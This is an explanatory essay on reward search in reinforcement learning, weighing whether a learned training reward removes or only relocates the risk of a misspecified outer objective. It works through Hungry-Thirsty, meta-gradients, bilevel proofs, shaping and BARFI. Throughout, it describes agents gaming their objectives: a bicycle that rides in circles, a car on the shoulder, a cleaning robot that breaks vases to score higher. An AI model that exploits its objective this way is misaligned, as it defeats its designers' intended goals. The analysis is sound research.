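# Does Learning the Reward Function Remove the Risk of Specifying the Wrong Goal, or Move It?

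## The designer's objective and the reward the agent trains on

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by giving it numerical rewards for what it does. A designer can let a search algorithm choose the reward function. The algorithm tries out different functions and keeps the one whose trained agent scores best on a separate objective. On one view, this only moves the risk of specifying the wrong goal, because people still write the separate objective by hand, and the reward function the search finds is harder to read. On the other view, it reduces the risk, because the separate objective can be shorter and easier to check than a reward function that has to steer the agent at every step.

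Some vocabulary first. The program that learns is the *agent*, and everything it acts on is the *environment*. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action and receives a reward. A vacuum robot, say, reads its position and its dirt sensor, rolls forward, and gets 1 point if it picked something up. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions: for every state, a probability for each available action. A run of states and actions is a trajectory or history, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards along it, usually with a discount on later ones:

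G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is weighted at about 37%. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to increase the expected return, and the learning algorithm works the same way wherever the rewards come from. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) counts this as a strength because it makes the framework general, but also as a weakness because it leaves open what makes a reward good and how to find one.

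### One reward, two jobs

A single reward function usually both evaluates the agent (a higher total means a better agent) and guides its learning. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) separates these two roles, and its chess example shows why. If the designer wants a program that wins as often as possible, a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss matches that aim exactly, but the program gets no feedback until the game ends. Such a reward is *sparse*, meaning it is zero almost everywhere. The designer might add some points for taking the opponent's queen, although capturing a queen is not itself the goal. This makes learning easier because the reward is *denser* (a dense reward gives feedback at most steps). Adding terms to a reward to guide learning is called *reward shaping*.

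Shaping can backfire. Sorg recounts a 1998 experiment in which researchers trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and gave it a small bonus for travelling in the right direction. The agent rode in circles because there was no matching penalty for travelling in the wrong direction.

Adding a potential-based shaping term to a reward provably leaves the best policy unchanged. The choice among these terms still matters, because rewards that agree on the best policy can differ a lot in how fast an agent learns from them (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022, *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*). So a designer who knows exactly what counts as success must still decide which reward to train the agent on.

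The dispute requires distinguishing three things that a single reward function combines. The *intended goal*, U, is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. The *outer objective*, F, is the written measure the designer uses to score trained agents. Papers also call it the fitness function, the designer reward, the primary reward or the extrinsic reward. The *training reward*, r, is the signal the agent learns from. In the chess example, F counts wins, and r might count wins and queens.

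### The optimal reward problem

Once F and r are separate, choosing r becomes an optimisation problem of its own:

r* = argmax over r in R of F(Alg(r))

R is the set of reward functions being considered. Alg is the learning algorithm and everything else the designer holds constant, such as the environment, the length of training and the amount of random exploration. Alg(r) is the agent produced by training on r, and F(Alg(r)) is that agent's score on the outer objective. The argmax picks the r with the highest score. This r is the *optimal reward*, r*. *Reward search* is any method that looks for r*.

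The agent searches for a policy that earns a high return under r. This search runs inside an outer one, which looks for an r that leads the agent to a policy that scores well under F. The agent may never receive F.

Papers differ in what F scores. In the 2009 formulation, it scores the agent's entire lifetime, including the time spent learning, averaged over a distribution of environments, so a reward can score higher by speeding up learning. Other formulations score only the trained agent. In both cases, r* is optimal for this learner, in these environments, among these candidate rewards, but it need not be the most accurate description of the task.

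Sorg points out that if R includes the outer objective F as a reward, training on r* is guaranteed to score at least as well on F as training on F directly, because r* is defined as the reward in R that maximizes that score. In practice, searches find approximations of r*, and the guarantee covers only the score on F.

Real agents are *bounded*, meaning that limits in planning, memory or learning keep them from fully maximising whatever reward they get. A different reward can make up for these limits, so an agent trained on it can score higher on the designer's objective, F, than one trained on F itself. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) varied one such limit, the number of moves an agent planned ahead. The agent hunted worms in a small grid, and from the worst starting position it needed eight moves of foresight to reach one. With eight or more,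 training on F was already optimal. With none, the agent moved at random whatever its reward. In between, a separate reward helped a great deal, sometimes as much as two extra moves of foresight. Sorg, Singh and Lewis conjecture that this pattern holds generally, so that the advantage of a separate training reward fades as agents become less limited.

### Hungry-Thirsty

Singh, Lewis and Barto introduced this distinction with an experiment in which an agent moves around a 6×6 grid, divided by barriers into four connected rooms. One corner has unlimited food and another has unlimited water. These locations vary between agents but stay fixed for each agent's lifetime of 75,000 steps. The agent can move, eat or drink. Eating relieves hunger for one step, but only works when the agent is not thirsty. Drinking relieves thirst, which then returns with probability 0.1 at each step. The designer's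 objective is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, with no credit for drinking.

The agents learned by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the return to expect from each action in each state. Candidate rewards could depend only on hunger and thirst, so each one amounted to four numbers between −1 and 1, and the experimenters tried 3,240 of them. For every candidate they simulated agents in randomly drawn worlds, computed each agent's fitness over its lifetime and took the average. (They repeated this for several learning rates and exploration rates, and credited each candidate with its best result.) The winner looked like this:

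| State of the agent | Outer objective, per step | Best training reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

Many of the 3,240 candidate rewards beat the best reward based on hunger alone, and all of those that did penalised thirst. Under the winning reward, a hungry agent loses an extra 0.04 per step if it is also thirsty. The useful range of penalties was narrow, and fitness peaked at 0.04. Some candidates kept their agents free of thirst far more of the time but did badly on fitness, because they rewarded not being thirsty so heavily that the agents didn't eat often enough.

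Drinking makes eating possible in all of these worlds, but an agent whose reward depends only on hunger has to discover this from delayed consequences within one lifetime. The search over rewards found this regularity once and built it into the reward. The water's location differs between worlds, so each agent still had to learn where it was.

Two later experiments used training rewards that differed even more from the outer objective. One, in the longer 2010 article by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, was a version of the worm hunt in which the agent could not see a worm until it stood on it, but planned as if it could see everything relevant. Fitness was the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. Agents trained on fitness itself got stuck and ate about 1 worm on average, while agents that moved at random ate about 60. Agents trained on the best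 reward the search found averaged about 409. That reward put a weight of 0.989 on doing things the agent had not done recently and 0.147 on eating.

In an example from Sorg's thesis, the training reward that best served the designer's objective sometimes ranked outcomes in the opposite order from the designer. The agent could eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or carry a worm across the grid without eating it and use it to get a fish, worth 1.0. Fishing earns more but takes about 12,000 steps to learn. For agents with lifetimes between roughly 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best training reward strongly rewarded eating worms and strongly penalized eating fish, because an agent that took up fishing would learn it too late to benefit. From 26,000 steps on, the best training reward penalized worms and rewarded fish. Agents trained on the best reward that kept the designer's ranking did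 not gain from fishing until their lifetimes reached about 40,000 steps.

These experiments use small, hand-built worlds chosen to make the effect visible. In all of them, F and U coincided by construction. For example, nobody wanted anything from the Hungry-Thirsty agents except steps without hunger. The experiments are therefore good evidence about how r can serve F, but they have no bearing on what happens when F is wrong.

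### Three ways to search

The 2009 search trained agents on every candidate reward and kept the one with the best score. Evolutionary methods are less exhaustive: they keep the better candidates, vary them and try again. Both treat the learner as a black box and use only its score. People also design rewards this way by hand. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, 92% of whom reported designing their most recent reward function by trial and error. Every candidate needs at least one full training run, so the approach is feasible for a reward consisting of four numbers but not for a neural network with many thousands of adjustable parameters.

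A language model can improve the guesses. Given a description of the environment and the task, it writes candidate reward functions as program code. The computer trains an agent on each candidate and ranks the results by F. In systems such as Eureka, the model then uses these results to write new candidates. The problem is the same as in 2009. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) defines it, in almost identical symbols, as finding the candidate reward function that maximises the fitness F of the agent that trains on it.

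Instead of guessing at better rewards, gradient methods calculate how a small change in the reward's adjustable parameters would alter the trained agent's score on F. When this calculation is possible, one can move the parameters in the direction that raises that score. The derivative of the outer objective with respect to the reward's parameters, taken through the agent's own learning, is called the *meta-gradient*. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the approach back to work by Sorg and colleagues in 2010, which adjusted rewards by gradient ascent while the agent was running. That algorithm suited agents that plan by looking ahead with a fixed procedure. Agents that are themselves learning are harder to handle, because the reward then affects their behavior only through changes in the policy.

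The search in *A Multi-Agent system for Multi-Objective constrained optimization* (2026) doesn't fit these descriptions neatly. A separate agent chooses a few weights over objectives that people have already defined, which makes the search much smaller but less flexible.

### The one-step meta-gradient

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, worked out the case of the learning agent. Their outer objective F is the expected return on a task reward rₑₓ, such as points in a video game. The agent trains on a sum,

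r = rₑₓ + λ · rᵢₙ(s, a; η)

where rᵢₙ is a learned bonus that a neural network computes from the state s and the action a. The network's parameters are η, and λ sets the weight of the bonus. The policy is another network, with parameters θ.

The agent plays an episode and takes an ordinary policy-gradient step, which raises the probability of actions that led to a high return:

θ′ = θ + α · G · ∇θ log π(a | s; θ)

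G is the return on the training reward from that moment on, α is the size of the step, and ∇θ denotes the gradient with respect to θ. (The real update adds up such terms over the episode.)

The search now needs to know how F at the new parameters θ′ depends on η. The learned bonus affects the policy only by way of θ′, so the chain rule splits the answer into two factors:

∇η F = ∇θ′ F · ∇η θ′

The left factor says how F changes when the new policy parameters change, and it is another policy gradient, this time with returns on the task reward alone:

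∇θ′ F ≈ Gₑₓ · ∇θ′ log π(a | s; θ′)

The right factor comes from differentiating the policy step. The old parameters θ count as constants, and the task reward doesn't depend on η, so only the bonus survives:

∇η θ′ = α · λ · ∇η Gᵢₙ · ∇θ log π(a | s; θ)

with Gᵢₙ for the discounted sum of bonuses from that moment on. Multiply the factors, take a step η′ = η + β · ∇η F, and repeat the whole cycle. In words, the search raises the bonus for an action if the resulting push on the policy points in a direction in which F rises, and lowers it if the push points the other way.

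Strictly, estimating the left factor requires a new episode generated with the new policy. To save data, Zheng and colleagues reuse the old episode and correct for the mismatch by weighting each action by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one.

In a minimal example, an agent makes one choice, left or right. It goes right with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and θ starts at 0, so p = 0.5. The outer objective is 1 for right and 0 for left, so F = p. The policy trains only on the learned reward, which is η for right and 0 for left, with η starting at 0. The expected training return is pη. Its gradient in θ is p(1 − p)η = 0.25η, so a policy step with α = 1 gives θ′ = 0.25η. The derivative of F with respect to η, through that step, is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. Because this is positive, the search raises η, and later policy steps make the agent more likely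 to go right, although it never receives the outer objective as a reward.

The method accounts for only one policy update ahead, so a bonus gets no direct credit for a benefit that appears only after thousands of updates. Other gradient methods are based on the end of training. For example, *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) evaluates the outer objective at a policy that is already optimal for the current reward.

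Zheng and colleagues tested their algorithm on 15 Atari games, using the game score as the task reward and training for 50 million steps per run. Agents with the learned bonus outscored agents trained on the task reward alone in all 15 games, and by more than 10% in nine. A simpler method, a small constant bonus for staying alive, beat the learned bonus in two games. The margins over the task reward alone probably overstate the learned bonus's benefit, because the researchers tried six values of λ and four of another setting and plotted the best results, while the agents trained on the task reward alone kept their default settings.

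They also ran five simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and gave the task reward only every 20 steps to make it sparse. Here they did not tune for individual bodies. The learned bonus improved performance on four of the five and hurt it on the fifth, a four-legged "ant".

In the most relevant experiment, the policy trained only on the learned reward, and the task reward served only to adjust that learned reward, as in the left-or-right example. On three of the five bodies, the agents did about as well as with the mixture; on one they did worse, and on one better. So the agent can learn from the training reward alone, but the outer objective still has to exist. In these experiments, the game or simulator supplied it.

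### When the outer objective differs from the intended goal

The optimal reward problem includes the designer's stated objective, F, but deliberately leaves out the designer's real preferences, U. Sorg mentions a designer who punishes a self-driving car for crashing and rewards it for arriving, then finds it driving on the shoulder because the reward didn't rule that out. Sorg writes that finding out a designer's real preferences is a separate problem, and in his own work he assumes "that the designer understands his or her own preferences". The dispute about reward search is largely about what happens without that assumption.

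Two kinds of failure are then possible. *Outer-objective error* occurs when the agent does worse on the intended goal because the outer objective differs from it. The car on the shoulder is an example if the designer also scores cars only by crashes and arrivals. *Training-reward error* occurs when the agent does poorly on the outer objective because the training reward leads it to do something else, as with the circling bicycle. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on either the outer objective or the training reward in a way that defeats its purpose.

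An invented cleaning robot puts numbers on the difference. The designer wants a clean room with the vases intact, and would trade ten units of dirt for one vase if it came to that:

U = dirt removed − 10 × vases broken

The designer writes down only the first half:

F = dirt removed

Depending on the training reward, the robot may learn one of three policies. Policy A scrubs one spot over and over, policy B cleans carefully, and policy C cleans fast and knocks over a vase.

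| Policy | Dirt removed | Vases broken | Outer objective F | Intended goal U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: scrubs one spot | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B: cleans carefully | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| C: cleans fast | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

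## The case that reward search only moves the specification problem

Of the robot's three policies, C scores highest on the outer objective, F, and lowest on the intended goal, U. Because F counts dirt and has no term for vases, a perfect reward search would find a training reward, r, that produces C. The search automates the step from F to r, so it does not correct the mistake the designer made earlier, when turning U into F.

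### The outer objective has to come from somewhere

People who build reward-search methods mostly concede this. Sorg describes a designer's goals as an ordering over histories, meaning that the designer can compare two runs of the agent and say which is better, if either is. Writing F is harder because it means ranking every possible run in advance, including runs nobody has pictured. Sorg wonders whether the designer of the self-driving car should also penalise speeding or changing lanes too often. A designer could easily forget both, though a passenger would notice either immediately. He writes that designers often discover that their goals "were defined poorly" only after the agent has achieved them.

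Researchers call getting these preferences from a designer *preference elicitation*. Sorg sets that task aside, which is reasonable in a study of bounded agents, but it means his results on how to choose r apply only when the designer already has the right F.

In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) criticize Eureka, which uses a fitness function to rank the rewards that its language model writes. They say that people who could write a good fitness function could arguably write an effective reward function just as easily. They call this a "chicken-and-egg dilemma" and think it is worst for complex tasks such as driving or handling objects with a robotic hand. They attribute it to Polanyi's paradox, the observation that people know more than they can put into words.

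Cardenoso and Caarls make a similar point about Eureka in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*. They write that Eureka "cannot autonomously define what 'good' performance is", and they call its fitness function a human-engineered "oracle". They say the effort goes into defining the metrics that make up this function, which is also hard for some tasks.

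Both groups propose systems that replace the hand-written fitness function with human judges or a language model, so they have some reason to stress its weaknesses. They also argue from how Eureka works rather than from a count of how often fitness functions turn out to be wrong.

The two complaints differ in strength. Cardenoso and Caarls's complaint requires only that somebody has to define good performance, which is plainly true for Eureka. Hazra and colleagues go further and suggest that defining it is about as hard as writing the reward. Taken literally, that is false for Hungry-Thirsty, where the experimenters knew F exactly and still needed a large search to find the best r. The dilemma is more convincing for driving, where a designer who can't say what good driving is can't write either function.

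### Splitting the shortfall

We can use some bookkeeping to make precise the claim that reward search moves the specification problem. This bookkeeping is an illustration, not a theorem from the literature.

Hold the learning algorithm, the environment and the set of candidate rewards fixed. Training on each candidate produces some policy, and these are the *reachable* policies. Let p_U be the reachable policy that scores highest on the intended goal, and p_F the one that scores highest on the outer objective. (Training on the optimal reward r* produces p_F.) Let p be the policy the designer actually ends up with. Adding and subtracting U(p_F) gives

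U(p_U) − U(p) = [U(p_U) − U(p_F)] + [U(p_F) − U(p)]

The left-hand side is the total shortfall, which is how much worse the designer does on the intended goal than with the best reachable policy. The bracket that compares p_U with p_F is the outer-objective error, which can't be negative because no reachable policy beats p_U on U. The bracket that compares p_F with p is how much training-reward error lowers performance on the intended goal, and this amount can be negative.

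Searching over rewards changes p, which appears only in the term for training-reward error. The outer-objective error depends on U, F and which policies are reachable, so no choice of r can change it.

The search can't detect it either. Two designers might have identical robots and rooms, but one wants the vases intact, while the other is about to throw them out and cares only about dirt. Both write F = dirt removed. If both searches start from the same random seed, they return the same training reward and the same policy. B is best for the designer who wants the vases intact and C is best for the other, so at least one of them gets the wrong policy no matter how many candidates the search tries.

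The robot's scores fill in the formula as follows.

| Reachable policies | Policy obtained | Outer-objective error | Cost of training-reward error | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| A, B | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, C | A | 8 | −1 | 7 |
| A, B, C | B | 8 | −8 | 0 |
| A, B, C | C | 8 | 0 | 8 |

If the robot is too slow to learn C, B is best on both measures, and the missing vase term does no harm. A better search helps here because getting stuck at A loses 7 units.

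Now suppose that C is reachable. Moving from B to C raises F from 8 to 10, so it counts as an improvement in the search, but it cuts U from 8 to 0 and the designer loses everything the robot had achieved. Optimising F badly can therefore protect U, though only by luck. A search that stops early at B leaves the designer with a clean room and all the vases. Even a search that stops at A, where the robot scrubs one spot over and over, does slightly better on the intended goal than a perfect search.

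The argument assumes a fixed set of reachable policies, but designers can change that set. Capping the robot's speed might make C unreachable, which would reduce the outer-objective error from 8 to 0 without changing F. But the designer has to know that fast robots break vases and that broken vases matter, because the search over r doesn't supply that knowledge.

The search also receives no feedback other than F. A language model that writes the candidates may draw on general knowledge that people dislike broken vases and add a penalty for them to one reward function. That candidate might well produce B, which scores 8 on F. A candidate without the penalty would produce C, which scores 10, so the search would discard the candidate with the penalty.

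The exception is when policies tie on F. Suppose the robot could also follow a policy D that removes 10 units of dirt and breaks nothing. C and D score the same on F, although D is worth 10 to the designer and C is worth nothing. Adding a vase penalty to the training reward would then not lower the score on F, so a candidate reward from the language model that included one could survive the ranking and tip the robot towards D. In a tie, the choice of training reward can therefore make a real difference to the intended goal, but the search does not select for that difference.

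### What convergence proofs cover

Several recent papers prove that a reward search converges, which might look like an answer to all this. They call the problem *bilevel* reinforcement learning, after its outer search over rewards and inner search over policies. Write Φ(x) for the outer loss of the policy that the agent learns from a reward with parameters x. (It is a loss, so lower is better, and it plays the role of −F.) The main theorem of *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* bounds the average squared gradient of Φ over T updates of the reward:

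(1/T) Σ ‖∇Φ(xₜ)‖² ≤ O(ε) + leftover errors

The algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, to reach the accuracy ε that the user asks for. More data does not remove the leftover errors, which come from neural networks that can't exactly represent the agent's future returns or its ideal policy.

A small gradient means small changes to the reward would barely alter the outer loss. The search may have found the best reward, or it may have stopped at a local optimum or on a plateau. So the theorem doesn't even guarantee that the search finds p_F, the reachable policy that scores best on the designer's own written measure.

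Gaur, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier proved a bound of about 1/ε³ samples, which they present as the first for continuous states and actions. Halving ε takes about eight times as much data under that bound and about four times as much under the newer one. This is progress in how quickly the search converges on Φ. Gaur, Singh and colleagues assume access to unbiased estimates of the outer objective's gradient, with bounded noise. Their proof therefore assumes that the designer can measure the outer objective properly, and it doesn't address whether that objective is the right one.

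The left-or-right agent shows that the two questions can have very different answers. It started at p = 0.5, and raising the learned reward for going right, η, increased F at a rate of 0.0625. Suppose the designer wanted the agent to go left, so that U = 1 − p, but F mistakenly credits going right. Raising η then lowers U at the same rate. As the search continues, p approaches 1 and the gradient of F shrinks towards zero, as a convergence theorem guarantees, while U falls from 0.5 towards 0.

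Human feedback does not change what these theorems cover. *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) studies a case in which judges compare recorded runs of the agent, and the outer loss measures how badly the learned reward predicts which run they prefer. The predictions come from a standard model in which judges are more likely to prefer the run with the higher total reward. The paper notes that "correct specification of the preference model is unnecessary", because the proof only requires that the judges' choices follow some fixed rule, given the two runs. The proof therefore also covers judges who always pick the video with the cleaner floor and never look at the shelf where the vase used to be.

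In the same paper, Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal also show how much a convergence proof can depend on assumptions about the inner level. Earlier proofs for continuous problems typically assume that wherever the policy's gradient is zero, the policy is already the best one for the current reward. They construct a smooth, well-behaved policy for which this is false. They avoid the assumption by keeping the policy close to a fixed reference policy, but their guarantee on the outer loss covers only policies close to that reference.

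None of this is a flaw in the mathematics. A theorem that holds for any sufficiently smooth outer objective, including bad ones, can't be evidence that a particular objective is good.

### A second object to inspect

Critics can argue that search leaves one source of error in place and also makes the designer's job harder, because there are now two functions to check. Instead of comparing one hand-written reward with the intended goal, the designer has to compare F with that goal and then examine r as well, because r shapes the agent's behaviour, including in situations where the search never scored it.

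Comparing r with F is not enough. In Sorg's fishing example, the best training reward for short-lived agents penalised eating fish, which the designer valued most. An inspector who rejected every reward that disagreed with F would have thrown out the best one. Judging that reward requires knowing how long the agent will live and how slowly it learns to fish. (And that reward was small enough to read, which a neural network with thousands of parameters is not.)

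This complaint makes hand-written rewards look somewhat better than they are. Most of the practitioners whom Booth and colleagues surveyed had worked by trial and error, and anyone who does so already judges trained agents by some standard, so the second object exists even without search. Search requires them to write that standard down, and colleagues can then read it and object to it.

But an unwritten standard has an advantage, because a designer who sees the robot smash a vase will change the reward even if no formula mentions vases. When people tune a reward by hand, they compare each result they look at with the goal they intended. An automated search that trains thousands of agents overnight scores them only by F. People can still watch the winning agent the next morning and revise F, but this safeguard depends on whether they do so and whether the damage is visible in the runs they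 watch.

### When moving the problem is worth it

Moving the specification problem can still be a good idea if it is easier to solve in the new place. The split into two brackets establishes that error in the outer objective survives the search, but not that a designer who uses search runs as large a risk as one who doesn't.

Comparing those risks requires knowing what the designer would have done otherwise. Suppose the designer would have written a reward by hand that pays the robot each time its brush touches a dirty patch, and the robot would have learned policy A. The shortfall is then 7. If C is out of reach, a search that uses F = dirt removed reduces the shortfall to 0. If C is within reach, a successful search raises it to 8. The outer objective is equally incomplete in both cases, but using it leaves the designer much better off when C is out of reach.

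An outer objective can also be quite wrong and still do no harm. Suppose the designer remembers the vases but misjudges their value, and writes

F = dirt removed − w × vases broken

B still scores 8, and C now scores 10 − w. Any w above 2 puts B on top. The correct value is 10, so a designer who writes 3 is off by more than a factor of three and still gets the best reachable policy. F doesn't have to match U everywhere. It has to put the right policy first among those the agent can reach, and how much precision that takes depends on how close the rivals are. (With w = 1, the robot breaks the vase.)

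The argument therefore doesn't fully support the word "only" in "only moves the problem." Because of how reward search is structured, some risk remains whenever the best policy for F is not the best one for U. But the claim that the risk is as large as before assumes that people make mistakes in outer objectives as often as in hand-written training rewards, and with equally bad consequences. Hazra and colleagues come close to asserting this when they write that a designer could produce an effective reward "just as easily" as a good fitness measure, but they offer it as a plausible argument about hard tasks and don't compare the two kinds of mistake.

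## The case that the outer objective is easier to get right

An outer objective has to define success but, unlike a training reward, doesn't have to teach the agent how to achieve it. People who defend reward search therefore expect designers to make fewer mistakes in specifying it. For example, a designer whose outer objective counts chess wins doesn't need to know what a queen is worth, and so can't get that number wrong.

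*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) builds on this difference. It describes practitioners who start with a simple reward for completing the task, then shape it with *auxiliary rewards* that convey how they think the agent should solve it. With reward search, the designer can keep the simple reward as the outer objective and let an algorithm work out the shaping.

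### What the outer objective can leave out

An outer objective can be much sparser than any reward an agent could learn from. A chess program needs guidance on individual moves, but a search over rewards only needs to know which trained program wins more games. (There is a limit. If every trained program loses every game, the search has nothing to go on.)

The designer can also choose an outer objective that is slow to compute. A robot that trains for a million steps needs a million training rewards. Scoring the finished robot might take only a hundred test runs, so the designer could use ten minutes of image analysis for each. This advantage is largest when the search scores only finished agents, because gradient methods such as the one by Zheng and colleagues use the outer objective throughout training.

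The outer objective doesn't need a derivative either. Evolutionary searches only rank candidates by score. Policy-gradient methods differentiate the probabilities of the agent's actions and use the score as an ordinary number, so a measure that jumps when a vase breaks is not a problem in principle.

An outer objective can score the agent's whole history, so it can also depend on facts that no single step reveals, such as whether a robot visited every room or ended the day with charge left in its battery.

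Sorg and colleagues' worm-hunting experiments show that the outer objective can be much simpler than the training reward. The outer objective only counted worms, while the training reward also needed a term for how recently the agent had taken the same action in the same place. That term was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the last time. Before weighting, repeating an action after one step earns 0, and repeating it after ten steps earns 0.9. To write this reward by hand, a designer would have to realise that the agent needs help exploring, find a formula that encourages it, and balance exploring against eating. The search did only the balancing, and Sorg and colleagues chose the formula themselves. Some knowledge of how to hunt worms therefore still came from people, but a poor formula would have shown up as a low worm count.

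### Repairing the robot's objective

Suppose at first that the cleaning robot can learn only policies A and B. Policy A scrubs one spot 50 times, while B scrubs 20 times across the room. If the designer writes a training reward by hand that gives one point per scrub, the robot learns A, and U = 1. A search over training rewards that uses dirt removed as its outer objective scores A at 1 and B at 8, so it keeps a training reward that produces B. This raises U to 8, and the designer doesn't have to work out how scrubbing relates to cleanliness.

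Now let C become reachable. The search switches to a reward that produces C, the designer finds the pieces on the floor and adds the missing term:

F = dirt removed − 10 × vases broken

C now scores 0 instead of 10, and a new search picks B again. The designer changed one line, and the number in it means that one vase is worth ten units of dirt, regardless of how the robot learns.

The same repair is harder in a hand-written training reward. Suppose the designer had kept the scrubbing bonus because it helps the robot get started, and had added a large bonus for dirt:

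r = scrubs + 5 × dirt removed − 10 × vases broken

| Policy | Scrubs | Dirt removed | Vases broken | Hand-written reward r | Corrected outer objective F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: scrubs one spot | 50 | 1 | 0 | 55 | 1 |
| B: cleans carefully | 20 | 8 | 0 | 60 | 8 |
| C: cleans fast | 30 | 10 | 1 | 70 | 0 |

C scores highest under r even though the vase penalty equals what a vase is worth to the designer. The other two terms have changed the rate at which the robot trades vases for dirt, so the penalty would have to exceed 20 for B to score highest. If the designer later doubles the bonus for dirt to speed up learning, the penalty has to exceed 30. Whenever the designer adjusts a term meant to help the robot learn, the terms that encode the goal may need adjusting again.

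This is the best argument for separating the two functions. It holds even if the outer objective is wrong at first, provided that somebody notices the vase and has the resources to run another search.

### Potential-based shaping

An older method also stops a designer's hints from overriding the task, and it needs no search. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proposed adding hints in a particular form. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which is higher for states that look more promising. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives

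r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where r is the original reward. The agent gains when it moves to a better state and pays when it moves back.

An agent in a corridor starts three squares from the goal. The potential is minus the distance to the goal, so it rises from −3 at the start to 0 at the goal. Without discounting, each step forward adds 1 to the agent's reward and each step back subtracts 1. An agent that walks straight to the goal collects 3. One that steps forward, back, and then forward three times also collects 3 (1 − 1 + 1 + 1 + 1). If the designer had rewarded steps forward without penalizing steps back, as in the bicycle experiment, the agent could have collected unlimited reward by pacing back and forth.

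The general argument works the same way. Along any trajectory, the potential of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the shaping terms add up to −Φ(s₀), the negative of the starting state's potential. The agent can't change where it starts, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays best. Ng and colleagues also showed that for any other form of shaping, there is some environment and some original reward for which the shaping changes the best policy.

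The guarantee covers the best policy, but bounded agents may never find it. Gupta and colleagues show that for a basic policy-gradient agent, potential-based shaping leaves the average update unchanged. From any step onward, the shaped return equals the original return minus the potential of the current state. That potential doesn't depend on which action the agent takes there, so subtracting it favours no action on average.

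Potential-based shaping can make individual updates noisier, though. If every action in a one-step task earns 1 and the designer optimistically sets the potential to 3, each update uses −2 instead of 1. The errors still average out, but the agent needs more data. Gupta and colleagues also cite Wiewiora's proof that, for Q-learning, the shaping is equivalent to starting with different estimates of action values. Good estimates can help a lot. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* cites several studies in which potential-based shaping sped up learning considerably.

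The standard guarantee also assumes that the potential depends only on the state and stays fixed. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* points out that in current systems both the learner and the available guidance change during training, for example as estimates improve or novelty wears off. A designer who updates the guidance during training needs a different guarantee.

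The method's most important limit for the dispute about specification is that it can't correct the reward the designer started with. If that reward counts dirt and ignores vases, C is the best policy both before and after shaping.

### Two levels in BARFI

Gupta and colleagues wanted designers to be able to give hints of any form, including bad ones. Their method, BARFI (short for "behavior alignment reward function's implicit optimization"), treats the hints as raw material for a reward search. The designer supplies a primary reward r_p, which defines the task, and an auxiliary reward r_aux. The agent trains on a mixture,

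r = η₁(s) + η₂(s) · r_p + η₃(s) · r_aux

The three functions of the state are learned, and η stands for all their parameters. The search can keep the auxiliary reward if it helps, or set η₃ to zero if it misleads the agent, or make η₃ negative in the states where that reward does harm.

The outer objective F is the expected return on the primary reward alone. BARFI also learns the agent's discount factor, written g here to distinguish it from the one in the task. Let θ̂(η, g) be the policy parameters at which the agent's learning settles when it trains on the mixture with discount factor g. The search then chooses η and g to maximise

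F(θ̂(η, g)) − μg

with μ setting the weight of the second term. That term penalises farsightedness, which looks odd until one considers what it does to the reward. Many mixtures may lead to the same final policy, and one of them simply ignores the auxiliary reward and leaves the agent with the sparse primary reward. Gupta and colleagues want the mixture that teaches fastest. Rewarding density wouldn't achieve this, because a reward of −1 in every state except the goal is dense and still gives no idea which way the goal lies.

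A small discount factor is a better test. At g = 0.99, a reward ten steps away keeps about 90% of its value, but at g = 0.5 it keeps about 0.1%. An agent with such a short horizon can do well on the primary task only if the training reward reflects almost immediately whether an action was good. At g = 0, the reward for each action would have to account for all of the action's later consequences. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* describes the same effect for potential-based shaping, where a good potential lets the agent use a shorter horizon. In BARFI's experiments, g started at 0.99 and the search lowered it as learning progressed.

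Gupta and colleagues also prove that some training reward could compensate for certain flaws in the learning algorithm. For example, common policy-gradient methods leave out a discounting factor that the exact gradient requires. The reward in the proof corrects for this by including the long-run value of every action under the current policy, which is roughly what the agent is trying to learn. So the proof shows that a suitable reward exists, but not that a search would find it.

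### The implicit gradient

Zheng and colleagues' meta-gradient measures how changing the reward would change the agent's next policy update. BARFI instead calculates how it would change the policy the agent has when it finishes learning. This calculation needs only the final policy, so the computer doesn't have to store the earlier updates.

Keep g fixed for simplicity. By the chain rule, the effect of the reward parameters on the outer objective is again a product:

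dF/dη = ∂F/∂θ̂ · dθ̂/dη

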